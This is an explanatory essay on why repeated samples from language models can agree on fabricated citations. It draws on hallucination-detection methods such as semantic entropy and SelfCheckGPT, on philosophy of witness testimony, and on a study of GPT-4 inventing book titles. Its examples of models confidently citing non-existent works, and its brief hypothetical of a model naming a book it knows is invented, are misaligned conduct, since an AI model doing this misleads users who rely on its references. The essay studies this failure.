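# What it shows when independent samples from a language model agree on a fabricated citation

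## Samples, fabricated citations and what agreement is taken to show

Large language models usually supply a scholarly reference when a user asks for one, but some of the works they cite do not exist. Suppose that a user asks in ten separate sessions for a source on the same point and receives the same author, title and year each time. The user then searches the library catalogues and finds no such book, even though the ten matching answers looked like good evidence that it existed.

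On the usual account, a model fabricates a citation when it has no information about a suitable source and produces something plausible instead. Agreement between samples is then surprising, because countless titles are plausible and ten sessions ought to yield ten different inventions. Repetition is still some evidence that a reference is real. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), an audit of 69,557 references from ten commercial models, references that came up at least twice under the same prompt matched a real work 88.9% of the time, while roughly one in nine matched nothing.

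### How a sample comes about

A model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the question and whatever it has already written. The software draws one token from those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the step. The probability of a whole answer *s* to a question *x* is therefore a product over its tokens:

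$$P(s \mid x) = \prod_i P(s_i \mid s_{<i}, x)$$

Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before each draw. At temperature *T*, the software raises every probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose a model is about to write a publication year and gives three candidates probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. At temperature 1 these stay the same, at 0.5 they become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and at 0 the software always takes the most probable token. Ten identical answers at temperature 0 therefore show little more than that the computation is repeatable. For this reason, Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, used temperature 0 when they wanted a single answer and temperature 1 when they wanted several to compare. Users cannot always set the temperature. Some of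 the 26 models that Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked for references in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* had no adjustable temperature and ran at the provider's default.

A sample is one answer drawn at random according to the probabilities that a model gives to possible answers. Samples are independent when they come from separate sessions. Within a single conversation, the first answer becomes part of the text that the model continues, so a second answer may copy it. Independent samples can still come from the same model. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) drew all their samples for a question from one model and varied only the random seed, the number that starts off the random draws. Such samples are like rolls of a loaded die, which do not influence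 one another but share the same bias.

Ten identical answers from ten samples show that the model strongly prefers one string of words. If the model gave that answer a probability of 0.5, all ten samples would match it about once in a thousand attempts; at a probability of 0.95, they would match it about 60% of the time. Ten out of ten therefore rules out, at the conventional 95% level, any probability below about 0.74. For a fifteen-token reference repeated word for word, that bound corresponds to an average probability of about 0.98 per token. More samples would measure the preference more precisely, but they would not show why the model has it.

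### What counts as a fabricated citation

A fabricated citation is a reference to a work that does not exist. In *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, Ansari (2026) classified 100 faulty references from papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. One credits "John Smith and Jane Doe" with an article on avatars in virtual environments and gives a journal, volume and page numbers, but the journal never published the article.

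Citing a real work with wrong details is a different error from fabricating a citation. Another reference in Ansari's collection names a real paper, on testing the reasoning of language models, but omits two of its authors, adds a researcher who did not write it, and moves it from a 2024 conference to a different one in 2023. Ansari classes 27 of the hundred references as mixing real and invented elements. This class includes both real papers with false authors and invented papers credited to real authors, but only the invented papers count as fabricated in the sense used here. According to *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), published rates are hard to compare because definitions vary so much between studies.

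Topaz and colleagues measured fabricated references separately from wrong author lists on real papers. They took 69 passages from biomedical papers, removed one reference from each, and asked the models to supply it without web search. They counted a reference as fabricated when its title matched no paper in four bibliographic indexes. Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% were fabricated; for the five models first released in 2026, it was 35.3%. When a model named a real paper and gave an identifier that led to it, the author list was correct in only 51.7% of cases. The typical error was a correct first author followed by invented coauthors. Samples may agree on a real title but differ on its authors, so anyone reporting agreement has to state which item the samples agree on.

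A reference can also be real and correctly described but not support the claim it is cited for. Scholars were making this mistake long before language models. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, call it a quotation error and found 46 studies of it in the medical literature, covering 32,000 quotations. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, estimate that 146,932 non-existent references entered three preprint servers and one archive of journal articles in 2025. They think that citing real works for claims those works do not support is a more common problem and harder to detect, but this is a judgment, because their audit did not measure it. Ten samples could all cite the same real paper for the same claim it does not support, and every check on whether the paper exists would pass.

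*Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026) points out that those checks can score a poorly indexed real work the same as an invented one. In practice, "does not exist" means that a competent search failed to find the work.

### Four things that agreement might show

When ten samples agree on a reference, a reader might conclude that the work exists, that the model has knowledge of it, that the model is truthful, or that the model is honest. These are different conclusions, but people easily move from one to another.

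Agreement between samples is only indirect evidence that a cited work exists. Agrawal and colleagues set out the usual reasoning. If a model gives similar answers to repeated questions about a reference, it is probably familiar with the reference from its training, and the reference is then "grounded", meaning traceable to something in the training data. They add that a grounded claim can be false, like the claim that people use 10% of their brains, which many texts repeat. The same can presumably happen with references. Ansari found one invented paper on depth estimation cited both in a NeurIPS 2025 paper and in the first version of an earlier preprint, and suspects that a model learned it from the preprint. If so, the reference is grounded even though the paper does not exist. Two groups of authors using similar models might also have received the same invention separately.

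A model knows something when it holds correct information stably and can use it in different questions. A right answer alone is not enough, because a model might produce the title of a real paper that was never in its training data, though Agrawal and colleagues found such lucky hits to be quite rare. Knowledge can also be partial, as when a model gives the correct first author but invents the coauthors. Since knowledge has to be correct, a model cannot know who wrote a book that does not exist, even if it consistently gives the same name.

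Truthfulness means not asserting falsehoods. Agreement by itself does not make answers truthful, since a model that names a non-existent book in ten sessions has asserted a falsehood ten times. Honesty means asserting only what one believes, whether or not it is true. If models can have something like beliefs, a model that believes the book exists gives ten false answers honestly, while one that represents the book as invented and names it anyway gives the same ten answers dishonestly. From outside, the two cases look alike. Agrawal and colleagues mention that some writers use honesty and truthfulness as other names for groundedness and correctness, but honesty is a poor match for groundedness, which depends on where a statement came from rather than on whether the speaker believes it.

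Claude Opus 4.8 declined 52.1% of the requests in the test by Topaz and colleagues, stating that it could not supply reliable bibliographic information. Ten such refusals would agree completely and could well be truthful and honest, but they would not show that the model knew any reference.

### Methods that rest on agreement

Several widely used techniques rely on the idea that samples agree when a model has the right answer and differ when it does not.

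The simplest is a majority vote. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, had a model write out its working for a problem many times over, discarded the working, and kept the most frequent final answer. With *m* samples and answers *a*₁ to *a*ₘ, the method returns

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$$

where the indicator 𝟙 is 1 when a sample gives the answer *a* and 0 otherwise. One of their problems concerns Henry, who makes a 60-mile bike trip and stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end; how far apart are the stops? Taking the most probable token at each step, Google's PaLM model subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. Two sampled answers took different routes, one computing 60 − 20 − 15 and the other 45 − 20, and both arrived at 25, which is correct. Over a whole set of grade-school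 problems, voting among 40 samples raised PaLM's accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4%. Wang and colleagues also found that the share of samples behind the winning answer rose with accuracy, and they proposed low agreement as a sign that the model "doesn't know". They describe the method as a "self-ensemble", since the voters are all one model.

Wang and colleagues argue that voting works because sound reasoning can take many paths to the one right answer, while mistakes are less likely to land on the same wrong one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that voting can still produce the right answer when a model is right only 30% of the time, so long as its wrong answers are spread thinly. But if the right answer has a probability of 0.3 and a single wrong answer has 0.4, taking more samples makes the wrong answer more likely to win. Voting recovers the model's most probable answer,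 and whether that answer is true depends on how the errors are distributed. There is some reason to expect errors in sums to be spread out, but it is much less clear that the same reason applies to references, because recalling who wrote a book does not involve several lines of working that could each go wrong in its own way.

Voting also needs answers that can be counted, such as numbers or options. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) extended the idea to ordinary prose. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model whose training data mentions Messi many times puts most of its probability on "footballer". After "John Smith is a", the probabilities are likely to be flat, so the next word is a guess that differs from sample to sample. SelfCheckGPT therefore takes one answer at temperature 0, draws twenty more at temperature 1, and asks a language model whether each of the twenty supports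 a given sentence of the original. A yes scores 0, a no scores 1, an unclear reply scores 0.5, and the sentence receives the average. Suppose the sentence says John Smith was born in Leeds. If four samples support it and sixteen do not, the score is 0.8, and the sentence is suspect. If all twenty support it, the score is 0, which on this scale marks the sentence as grounded in valid information, even if John Smith was born in York.

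Manakul and colleagues tested the method on 1,908 sentences that GPT-3 had written about people with Wikipedia articles. Of these sentences, 73% were wholly or partly wrong, and the method identified them better than GPT-3's token probabilities did. Researchers still use the method as a baseline, for instance in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026).

Semantic entropy, the method of Farquhar and colleagues, measures disagreement over meanings instead of wordings. The model answers a question ten times at temperature 1. A language model then sorts the answers into clusters, placing two in the same cluster when each entails the other in the context of the question, so that "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" count as one answer. The semantic entropy is the entropy of the distribution over clusters:

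$$SE(x) = -\sum_{c} P(c \mid x)\,\log P(c \mid x)$$

Where the model's probabilities are not available, the share of samples that fall in a cluster stands in for *P*(*c* | *x*). Asked which European country has fado as its national music, Llama 2, an open model from Meta, kept answering Portugal in slightly different words. If ten answers all fall in one cluster in this way, the entropy is −1 × ln 1 = 0. If they split five, three and two, it is

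$$-(0.5\ln 0.5 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.2\ln 0.2) \approx 0.35 + 0.36 + 0.32 = 1.03$$

and ten answers with ten different meanings would give ln 10, or about 2.30. Nothing in the formula refers to the truth. Ten answers of "Portugal" and ten identical references to a book that does not exist both score 0.

Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy reached an average AUROC of 0.790, against 0.691 for entropy computed on the exact wording. AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random right one, and guessing gives 0.5. The improvement suggests that many of the errors those models made varied from sample to sample.

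Farquhar and colleagues limit semantic entropy to detecting what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that an irrelevant detail such as the random seed can change them. For example, when asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gives the correct variant of a protein and sometimes a neighbouring one. The researchers exclude errors that a model learned from its training data and repeats, falsehoods it produces in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning, because these have different causes and need different remedies. Others who recommend the method often omit this restriction. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, an article for medical readers, recommends semantic entropy as a safety gate and explains that when the samples agree, the answer "is more trustworthy". That is true on average,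 but a fabricated reference that comes back unchanged in ten sessions is not arbitrary, so it is not the kind of error the method was meant to catch. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that semantic entropy detects such repeated wrong answers about as well as guessing, and sometimes worse.

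## When agreement between witnesses is evidence, and when it is not

Majority voting and semantic entropy both assume that answers are more likely to agree when they are right. Philosophers debated this idea about human witnesses long before language models existed, and they identified a further assumption behind it that is easy to overlook.

In 1946 the American philosopher C. I. Lewis gave the classic statement of the idea that agreement between independent witnesses can be evidence even when none of them is very reliable. Any one report may do little to confirm the story, and the story may have been improbable from the start, but Lewis held that the agreement makes it highly probable. A false witness could have told a great many stories, so any particular false one is, in his words, "one out of so very large a number of equally possible choices" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of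 Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*). For several false witnesses to match by chance would be like drawing repeatedly from a huge lot of marbles and getting the only white one every time.

### Many ways to be wrong

Bayes' theorem puts the argument into numbers. Let *A* be the claim and *E*₁ to *E*ₙ the reports that assert it. Provided the reports are independent in a sense explained below, the odds on the claim after hearing them are

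$$\frac{P(A \mid E_1,\dots,E_n)}{P(\neg A \mid E_1,\dots,E_n)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(\neg A)} \times \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(E_i \mid A)}{P(E_i \mid \neg A)}$$

Each factor in the product is a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the report if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

Suppose a car drives off after an accident and 10,000 number plates are equally likely. Each witness reads the plate correctly one time in five and otherwise reports one of the other 9,999 at random. After one report, the probability that the named plate is the right one is 0.20. If a second witness names the same plate, the probability rises to 0.998. Now suppose there are only four suspects, and each witness picks the right one 40% of the time and otherwise chooses at random among the other three. These witnesses are right twice as often, yet a second matching report raises the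 probability only from 0.40 to 0.57. A full reference, with author, title, journal and year, can be wrong in even more ways than a number plate, which is why ten matching references look so convincing.

The sense of independence that the formula requires is conditional independence. For two reports it means that

$$P(E_2 \mid E_1, A) = P(E_2 \mid A) \quad\text{and}\quad P(E_2 \mid E_1, \neg A) = P(E_2 \mid \neg A)$$

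The condition means that, for someone who already knows whether the claim is true, learning that one witness made it does not change the chance that the other will. The reports may still be correlated. Barnett points out in *Belief Dependence* that two people who each answer correctly five times in six must agree at least two-thirds of the time, because both are usually right. The condition allows this kind of correlation but rules out correlation from any other source.

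Lewis's argument depends most on the equation for a false claim. Lewis wrote that the agreement would be very unlikely on any hypothesis except truth-telling, and this is correct when the witnesses make their errors independently. But suppose the two witnesses to the accident never saw the plate and both got the number from the same neighbour, who reads plates correctly one time in five. Their reports will match whether the neighbour was right or wrong, so the probability that the number is correct stays at 0.20. The neighbour is a common cause, a single source that makes several reports agree even though none of the witnesses checked the fact.

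### Credibility and coherence

Lewis also held that each witness must have some credibility to begin with. Laurence BonJour, who defended coherentism, the view that beliefs are justified by how they fit together, disagreed in 1985. He argued that if the witnesses are truly independent, enough agreement will leave truth-telling as the only available explanation, however little anyone trusted them beforehand. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Huemer in 1997 and Erik Olsson in 2002 proved Lewis right, given conditional independence. A report from a witness with no credibility does not change the probability of the claim, which means the witness is equally likely to make the report whether the claim is true or false. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and multiplying any number of these ratios still gives 1, so agreement can only add to credibility that the witnesses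 already have. Roche, in *Witness agreement and the truth-conduciveness of coherentist justification*, accepts the result but argues that BonJour's general view survives it, because coherentists need not deny that single beliefs have some credibility.

BonJour's intuition still has some merit. If ten people with no information name the same plate out of 10,000, the match needs an explanation. It casts doubt on the assumption that they guessed independently. It isn't evidence that they named the right plate, because independent guessers would be exactly as unlikely to agree on the right plate as on any given wrong one.

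Huemer later came to think that the usual condition misstates what people mean by independence. Huemer's revised version requires only that, given the first report, the second is more probable if the claim is true than if it is false. In the encyclopedia's entry, Olsson defends the usual condition on the ground that it has proved useful across philosophy and computer science. Huemer's version is of little help with samples from a model, because it amounts to saying that the second report is further evidence, and we are trying to find out whether a second matching sample is.

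More coherent testimony is not always more likely to be true, even when the witnesses are independent and credible. *Solving the Riddle of Coherence* describes the common-sense intuition that, other things being equal, people may be more confident in a story the more coherent it is. In 2003 Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proved that no measure of coherence makes this true in every case. They constructed two sets of three statements each and showed that which set is more likely to be true depends on how reliable the witnesses are. Olsson reached a similar result in 2005 with just two witnesses who make the same claim.

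An invented case shows how the order can flip. Each witness has some chance of being a perfect truth-teller and otherwise picks a claim at random, favouring claims in proportion to how probable they were beforehand. If the chance of a truth-teller is 20%, two matching reports raise a claim that started at 0.01 to a probability of 0.87, and a claim that started at 0.30 to only 0.59. The more surprising match leaves its claim more probable, as Lewis would expect. If the chance of a truth-teller is 2%, the figures are 0.09 and 0.33. The more surprising match is still the stronger evidence, because it multiplies the odds on its claim by about 9 and the other match by only about 1.1, but its claim started out so improbable that it remains the less probable of the two. So the probability of a matching reference depends on how probable it was beforehand and how reliable the witnesses are, as well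 as on its fine detail.

### Jurors who have all seen the same evidence

Lewis's argument requires independence given the truth. Samples from separate sessions lack it, even though they do not affect one another. Suppose someone knows that a certain book does not exist and has watched nine sessions name it. If the samples were independent given the truth, those nine answers would not help predict the tenth. In fact they help a great deal, because they show that this model, when asked this question, puts a high probability on that title.

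Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, worked out what this structure means for courts. Condorcet's jury theorem says that if every juror is more likely than not to be right, and the votes are independent given the defendant's guilt or innocence, then the chance of a correct majority approaches certainty as the jury grows. Dietrich and List thought this plausible if each juror viewed the crime scene from a different spot and so brought new evidence. But real jurors sit through the same trial, so if the wind has blown an innocent person's hair to the scene, the same hair misleads them all. Someone who knows the defendant is guilty and has seen ten jurors vote "not guilty" should expect the eleventh to do the same.

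In Dietrich and List's model, the truth affects the votes only through the evidence. Each juror has a better than even chance of reading the evidence as an ideal observer would. As the jury grows, the majority becomes practically certain to match the ideal reading, but its chance of being right only approaches the chance that the evidence is not misleading. If jurors match the ideal reading 70% of the time and the evidence misleads in one case out of ten, a majority of three is right about 73% of the time, compared with 78% on Condorcet's assumptions. With 101 jurors, the figure is practically 100% on Condorcet's assumptions but 90% in this model, and adding more jurors will not raise it.

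Unanimity does not lift the limit. Let *r* be the prior probability of guilt, *p*₁ the chance that the evidence points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and *p*₀ the chance that it points to innocence when the defendant is innocent. As a unanimous jury grows, the probability of guilt after a "guilty" verdict approaches

$$\frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{1-r}{r}\cdot\dfrac{1-p_0}{p_1}}$$

If *r* is 0.5 and the other two values are 0.9, the limit is 0.9. A court that convicts only when the probability of guilt is above 0.95 could then never convict based on the votes, even if they were unanimous among ten million jurors, as in Dietrich and List's example.

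Earlier theorists had studied juries in which some members follow an opinion leader. In those models, a larger jury still approaches certainty, only more slowly, as long as the correlation is not too strong. When jurors share the same evidence, a larger jury instead approaches a limit short of certainty. Discounting repeated samples by a fixed proportion does not account for this limit, because a user who counts ten matching samples as three independent witnesses, and a hundred as thirty, will still end up certain.

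For a language model, the samples correspond to the jurors, and the evidence is what the model retains from training together with the wording of the question. The comparison favors the model in one respect. A large enough jury reaches the best possible reading of its evidence, but repeated sampling can recover only the model's most probable answer, which may be a poor reading of its training data.

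In section 265 of *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines a man who buys several copies of the morning paper to assure himself that the news in it is true. Comparing the copies might reveal a smudge or a missing page in one of them, but any mistake the reporter made will be in every copy.

### Experts who follow one another

People who share a source don't always simply repeat it, and philosophers disagree about how much their agreement is worth. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks whether a layperson choosing between two experts should give weight to the fact that one has more supporters. He describes a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Each follower is exactly as accurate as the guru, but the followers add no evidence beyond the guru's own word, however many there are. The same is true of people who pass on a rumour uncritically.

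Goldman's proof separates the evidence of two believers into two factors. Write *X* for the first expert's believing a hypothesis *H* and *Y* for the second expert's believing it. Then

$$\frac{P(X, Y \mid H)}{P(X, Y \mid \neg H)} = \frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \neg H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \neg H)}$$

A blind follower is certain to share the expert's belief whether it is true or false, so the last fraction is 1/1 and the follower's agreement adds no evidence. The same is true of someone who adopts the expert's opinions only 80% of the time, or 40%, if the percentage is the same for true opinions as for false ones. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". The second opinion adds evidence only if *Y* is more likely to agree with *X* when *X* is right than when *X* is wrong.

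Goldman sees two ways for a second expert's agreement to add evidence. The second expert may bypass the first, like a separate eyewitness or a scientist who runs a separate experiment. Or the second expert may listen to the first one's reasons, look for objections, and agree only after finding that the objections fail. John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a layperson could presume that experts are independent unless there is evidence to the contrary. Goldman rejected this because people who work in the same field have very often learned from the same third party, even if neither has influenced the other. Samples from one model can't be presumed independent, because they are known to share a source.

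Coady, in *When experts disagree*, objects that the principle behind Goldman's argument is not true in general, that the formal proof depends on an illegitimate assumption, and that the examples are unconvincing. Jennifer Lackey went further in 2013 and argued that dependent believers can still add evidence. Barnett explains her argument with a logic exam in which Anna and Beth give different answers and Chad takes his from Beth. If Chad checked Beth's answer before copying it, or at least satisfied himself that she was good at logic, his agreement makes her answer more credible. Lackey calls this autonomous dependence. If Chad copied blindly, Lackey agrees that his answer adds no evidence, but she gives a different reason, which is that he formed his belief irrationally and so is not Beth's equal as a thinker.

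Barnett replies with a case in which nobody copies and nobody is irrational. Millions of people judge the sex of a chicken from its strut, using a method that is right 90% of the time, that no one ever misapplies, and that each person may have discovered separately. When they all judge a chicken to be male, the probability that it is male is 0.9, the same as if only one person had judged it. Barnett concludes that dependence is about whether one opinion predicts another, and that it doesn't require influence. If someone could have been certain in advance that the second opinion would match the first, the match adds no evidence. For two people who are each right five times in six, one opinion gives a probability of about 0.83. A second, matching opinion raises it to about 0.96 if the two are conditionally independent, but leaves it at 0.83 if the match was inevitable. Agreement can even be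 stronger evidence than it would be from independent sources, for instance when two people have complementary skills and almost never make the same mistake.

Much of this dispute seems to be about what to call "dependent". If Chad checks the answer before copying it, he is on the second of Goldman's two routes, and Goldman, Lackey and Barnett would all count his agreement as evidence. None of them gives a reason to count the agreement of an ordinary repeated sample. The sample cannot be a check on the earlier answer, because that answer does not appear in the new session, and it is not a separate observation, because it comes from the same model. This would not apply to a session in which the model looked the title up in a library catalogue before answering.

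The chicken-sexers are a closer match for samples than the guru's followers, since samples do not influence one another. Samples do vary, but another of Barnett's cases suggests that this variation does not make them any more independent. Chad rolls a die and copies Beth's answer unless he rolls a six, in which case he writes the opposite. Nobody can predict his answer with certainty, and he is right more often than not if Beth is reliable enough. But his answer is worthless to someone who already knows Beth's, because the die has nothing to do with logic. Likewise, the random draws in a language model have nothing to do with whether a book exists. The analogy is imperfect because users seldom see the model's preference directly, as they might see Beth's exam paper, so they do learn something from the first few samples.

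### The ceiling on repetition

How much the first few samples add, and where the gain stops, depends on how a model's fabrications are distributed. The figures below are illustrative. A user asks repeatedly for a source, and a particular reference might be in one of three situations:

| Situation | Prior probability | Chance that a sample names the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Real, and the model recalls it | 0.50 | 0.90 |
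| Fabricated, one of many scattered inventions | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Fabricated, with one dominant wording | 0.05 | 0.90 |

After *n* samples that all name the reference, the probability that it is real is

$$P(\text{real} \mid n) = \frac{0.50 \times 0.9^n}{0.50 \times 0.9^n + 0.45 \times 0.05^n + 0.05 \times 0.9^n}$$

After one sample names the reference, the probability that it is real is 0.45/0.5175, or about 0.870. A second match raises this to 0.907 because it nearly rules out the scattered inventions, which have only a 0.0025 chance of matching twice. That leaves two serious candidates, the real reference and the dominant fabrication. Each comes up in 90% of samples, so further matches leave the odds between them at 0.50 to 0.05, and the probability that the reference is real can never exceed 10/11, or about 0.909. Dietrich and List's limit for unanimous juries gives the same figure if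 the prior is 0.5 and the model favours every real reference and one fabrication in ten.

It is easy to miss the ceiling by using an average. Across both kinds of fabrication, the chance that a sample names the reference is (0.45 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.90)/0.50, which is 0.135. That average is correct for the first sample, but a user who applies it to every sample multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.135, or 6.67, each time:

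| Matching samples | Correct likelihood ratio of the latest sample | Probability that the reference is real | Probability if every fabrication had the average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.67 | 0.870 | 0.870 |
| 2 | 1.46 | 0.907 | 0.978 |
| 3 | 1.03 | 0.909 | 0.997 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.909 | above 0.99999999 |

After ten samples, the averaged calculation puts the odds at more than 170 million to one, but the correct odds are ten to one. The calculation is wrong because it treats the samples as conditionally independent. Once a fabricated reference has come up, it is more likely to be one with a dominant wording. Its chance of coming up again therefore rises from 0.135 to about 0.62, and after two appearances to about 0.88.

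The ceiling depends mainly on what share of fabrications have a dominant wording. If half did, instead of one in ten, the ceiling would be two-thirds.

The ceiling is exact only because the real reference and the dominant fabrication come up equally often. If the fabrication came up in 80% of samples, ten matches would raise the probability that the reference is real to about 0.97. If it came up in 95%, ten matches would give 0.85, which is lower than after two, so further matches would have begun to count against the reference. A user cannot tell from the samples which case applies. A catalogue search is much more informative. If a search misses a real work one time in ten and never finds one that does not exist, a single failed search would lower the probability from 0.909 to 0.50, however many samples had agreed.

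## GPT-4 gives the same authors for a book that does not exist

The value of a second or third matching sample depends on how many of a model's fabrications have one dominant wording. Agrawal and colleagues gathered some of the earliest evidence on this in a study they posted in 2023 and published in 2024. The models they tested are old now, so the error rates are a poor guide to current ones. The study is still useful because they asked a model the same question about fabricated works in separate sessions and recorded when the answers matched.

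### A thousand titles from each model

The researchers randomly picked 200 of the 543 topics in the Association for Computing Machinery's classification scheme for computer science. They asked each of six models for the titles of five existing references on each topic, which gave 1,000 titles per model. They then searched Bing for each exact title and counted it as fabricated if the search found nothing. By this measure, GPT-4 fabricated 46.8% of its titles, ChatGPT 59.6% and GPT-3 73.6%. Three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 fabricated between 66.2% and 76.7%.

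Four computer scientists labelled 100 of GPT-4's titles by hand. One agreed with Bing on all 100, and the other three agreed on 99 each. But the search makes mistakes. The closest match for one title classed as fabricated, "Intellectual Property Law and Policy in the Digital Economy", has exactly the same wording.

The annotators counted a near-miss title as real if the difference could be a human error, such as a missing "an" in a subtitle. But they counted "Theory of Computation: Design and Practise" as fabricated, although "Theory of Computation" is a real title. Agrawal and colleagues concede that a title is hard to classify as simply real or fabricated when it contains a real title or forms part of one.

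### Asking whether it exists, and asking who wrote it

The researchers tested whether a model could detect its own fabrications without looking anything up. They used a direct question, asking the model whether a work with a given title existed. One version contained only this question, another added that a language model had produced the reference, and a third also included other references for comparison. The model answered each version ten times, and the score was the share of yes answers.

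In three separate sessions, the model answered an indirect question about who wrote the work. The same model then compared the answers in pairs and estimated how much the names overlapped, from 0 to 100%. The score was the average of these estimates. A reply that listed no authors counted as no overlap.

The idea came from police interviews, where the standard advice is to question witnesses separately and ask open questions. Two witnesses who saw nothing may both say yes when asked whether the suspect had a gun in the right hand, but their stories will probably differ if they have to describe what the suspect was holding. This is a practical use of Lewis's argument about false witnesses, although here all three sessions draw on the same model.

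For GPT-4, the indirect question reached an AUROC of 0.878, and the plain question, the best of the direct ones, reached 0.887. The indirect question did better than the direct ones for ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2. Averaging the direct and indirect scores gave the best result for every model, but no method was effective for GPT-3 or the two smaller Llama 2 models.

The researchers also printed the indirect scores for 30 real and 30 fabricated GPT-4 titles, chosen at random:

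| Agreement on authors | Real titles | Fabricated titles |
|---|---|---|
| Complete (score 1) | 19 | 1 |
| Partial | 9 | 3 |
| None (score 0) | 2 | 26 |

In this sample, complete agreement was 19 times as likely for a real title as for a fabricated one. Since 53.2% of GPT-4's titles were real, this likelihood ratio would raise the probability that a title is real to about 0.96. The estimate is fragile because it depends on a single fabricated title. If two fabricated titles had shown complete agreement, the ratio would have been 9.5 and the probability about 0.92.

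The usual account is right for most fabricated titles, and GPT-4's guesses varied from sample to sample. Agreement on a fabrication was the exception, at least in this experiment, and it needs a separate explanation.

### Hillier and Lieberman

GPT-4 fabricated the title "Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making". When Agrawal and colleagues asked it who wrote the book, it named Frederick S. Hillier and Gerald J. Lieberman in all three sessions. Hillier and Lieberman wrote a real book called "Introduction to Operations Research". GPT-4 also fabricated the title "Exploratory Data Analysis and the Role of Visualization". In two of three sessions, it credited this to John W. Tukey, who wrote the classic "Exploratory Data Analysis".

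All three answers were false, because the question was about the longer title and nobody wrote a book with that title. The names do come from a real textbook with a shorter title, which a user who searched for them would soon find, so a librarian might say that GPT-4 had the right authors and slightly misremembered the title. That textbook is probably the common cause of the agreement, since whatever GPT-4 retained of it led to the same two names in every session.

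Three sessions are too few to measure how strong that pull was, since three matches out of three rule out only match probabilities below about 0.37 at the 95% level. Each question also supplied the invented title, so the sessions agreed only on its authors, which is easier than inventing the same title from scratch.

A real book with a similar title does not guarantee agreement. The one fabricated title in the sample with a score of 1, "Enterprise Modeling: Tackling Business Challenges with the 4EM Approach", resembles the real "Enterprise Modeling with 4EM: Perspectives and Method". But "Language Models and their Applications to Information Retrieval" scored 0, even though a real work is called "Language models for information retrieval", and "Digital Decisions: The Intersection of e-Government and American Federalism" scored 0.78, though the researchers could find no close match. These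 cases are too few to show why agreement varies, but several other studies provide relevant evidence.

### How a title narrows the authors

In GPT-4's training data, "Introduction to Operations Research" presumably appeared many times next to "Hillier" and "Lieberman", in reading lists, reviews and reference lists. Those two names still get most of the probability when "and Decision Making" is added to the title. "Network Services: Management Strategies and Techniques", which GPT-4 also invented, fits hundreds of possible authors about equally well, so GPT-4 gives a different answer in each of three sessions.

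Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, tested this kind of association under controlled conditions, using surnames in place of the familiar phrases in an invented title. They invented 20,000 people, gave each a birthplace, university, employer and other attributes, and trained small models on half of them. With probability ρ, a person's surname determined an attribute such as birthplace. Otherwise the attribute was random. When ρ was high, models asked about people who were not in the training data tended to give the birthplace that went with the surname. Several methods of detecting errors worked well at ρ = 0 and poorly at 0.9. Teaching the models to answer "I don't know" about unfamiliar people also worked less well as ρ rose, and larger models, up to about a billion parameters, did no better.

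The same researchers looked for the effect in full-sized models, including GPT-5. They drew ten answers to each question in SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and measured how closely the most common answer was linked to the things named in the question. They calculated this by dividing the number of Wikipedia articles that mention both by the number that mention either. The stronger the link, the larger the share of the ten answers that agreed. Their averages appear to include right answers as well as wrong ones, so correct answers may account for some of the increase.

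One of their examples resembles the Hillier case. When asked which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020, a model answered the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). The right answer is the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. On the Wikipedia measure, "computer scientist" has an overlap of 0.0785 with the ACM and 0.0099 with the Academy. The model seems to have based its answer on Adve's profession rather than on facts about Adve herself.

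Such associations would be hard to train away. Wang and colleagues prove that a simplified type of model will learn them if it generalises well. A model that only stored its training examples would avoid the problem, and its errors would be trivial to detect, but it would be useless for new questions.

### Stock titles and famous names

Academic titles follow patterns, so plausible ones are easy to invent. Agrawal and colleagues found that many fabricated titles combined pieces of real ones. "Privacy-Preserving Attribute-Based Access Control in Cloud Computing", for example, could combine a real title that ends in "for Grid Computing" with another, "Access Control in Cloud Computing". Others took the form "A survey on X", for a topic that had no such survey. Direct questions often failed on titles like these because the titles sound real. Of the 30 fabricated GPT-4 titles in the sample, 15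 have a colon and a subtitle, as do 16 of the 30 real ones. Stock patterns reduce the number of likely inventions, but far too many remain for patterns alone to produce the same title every time.

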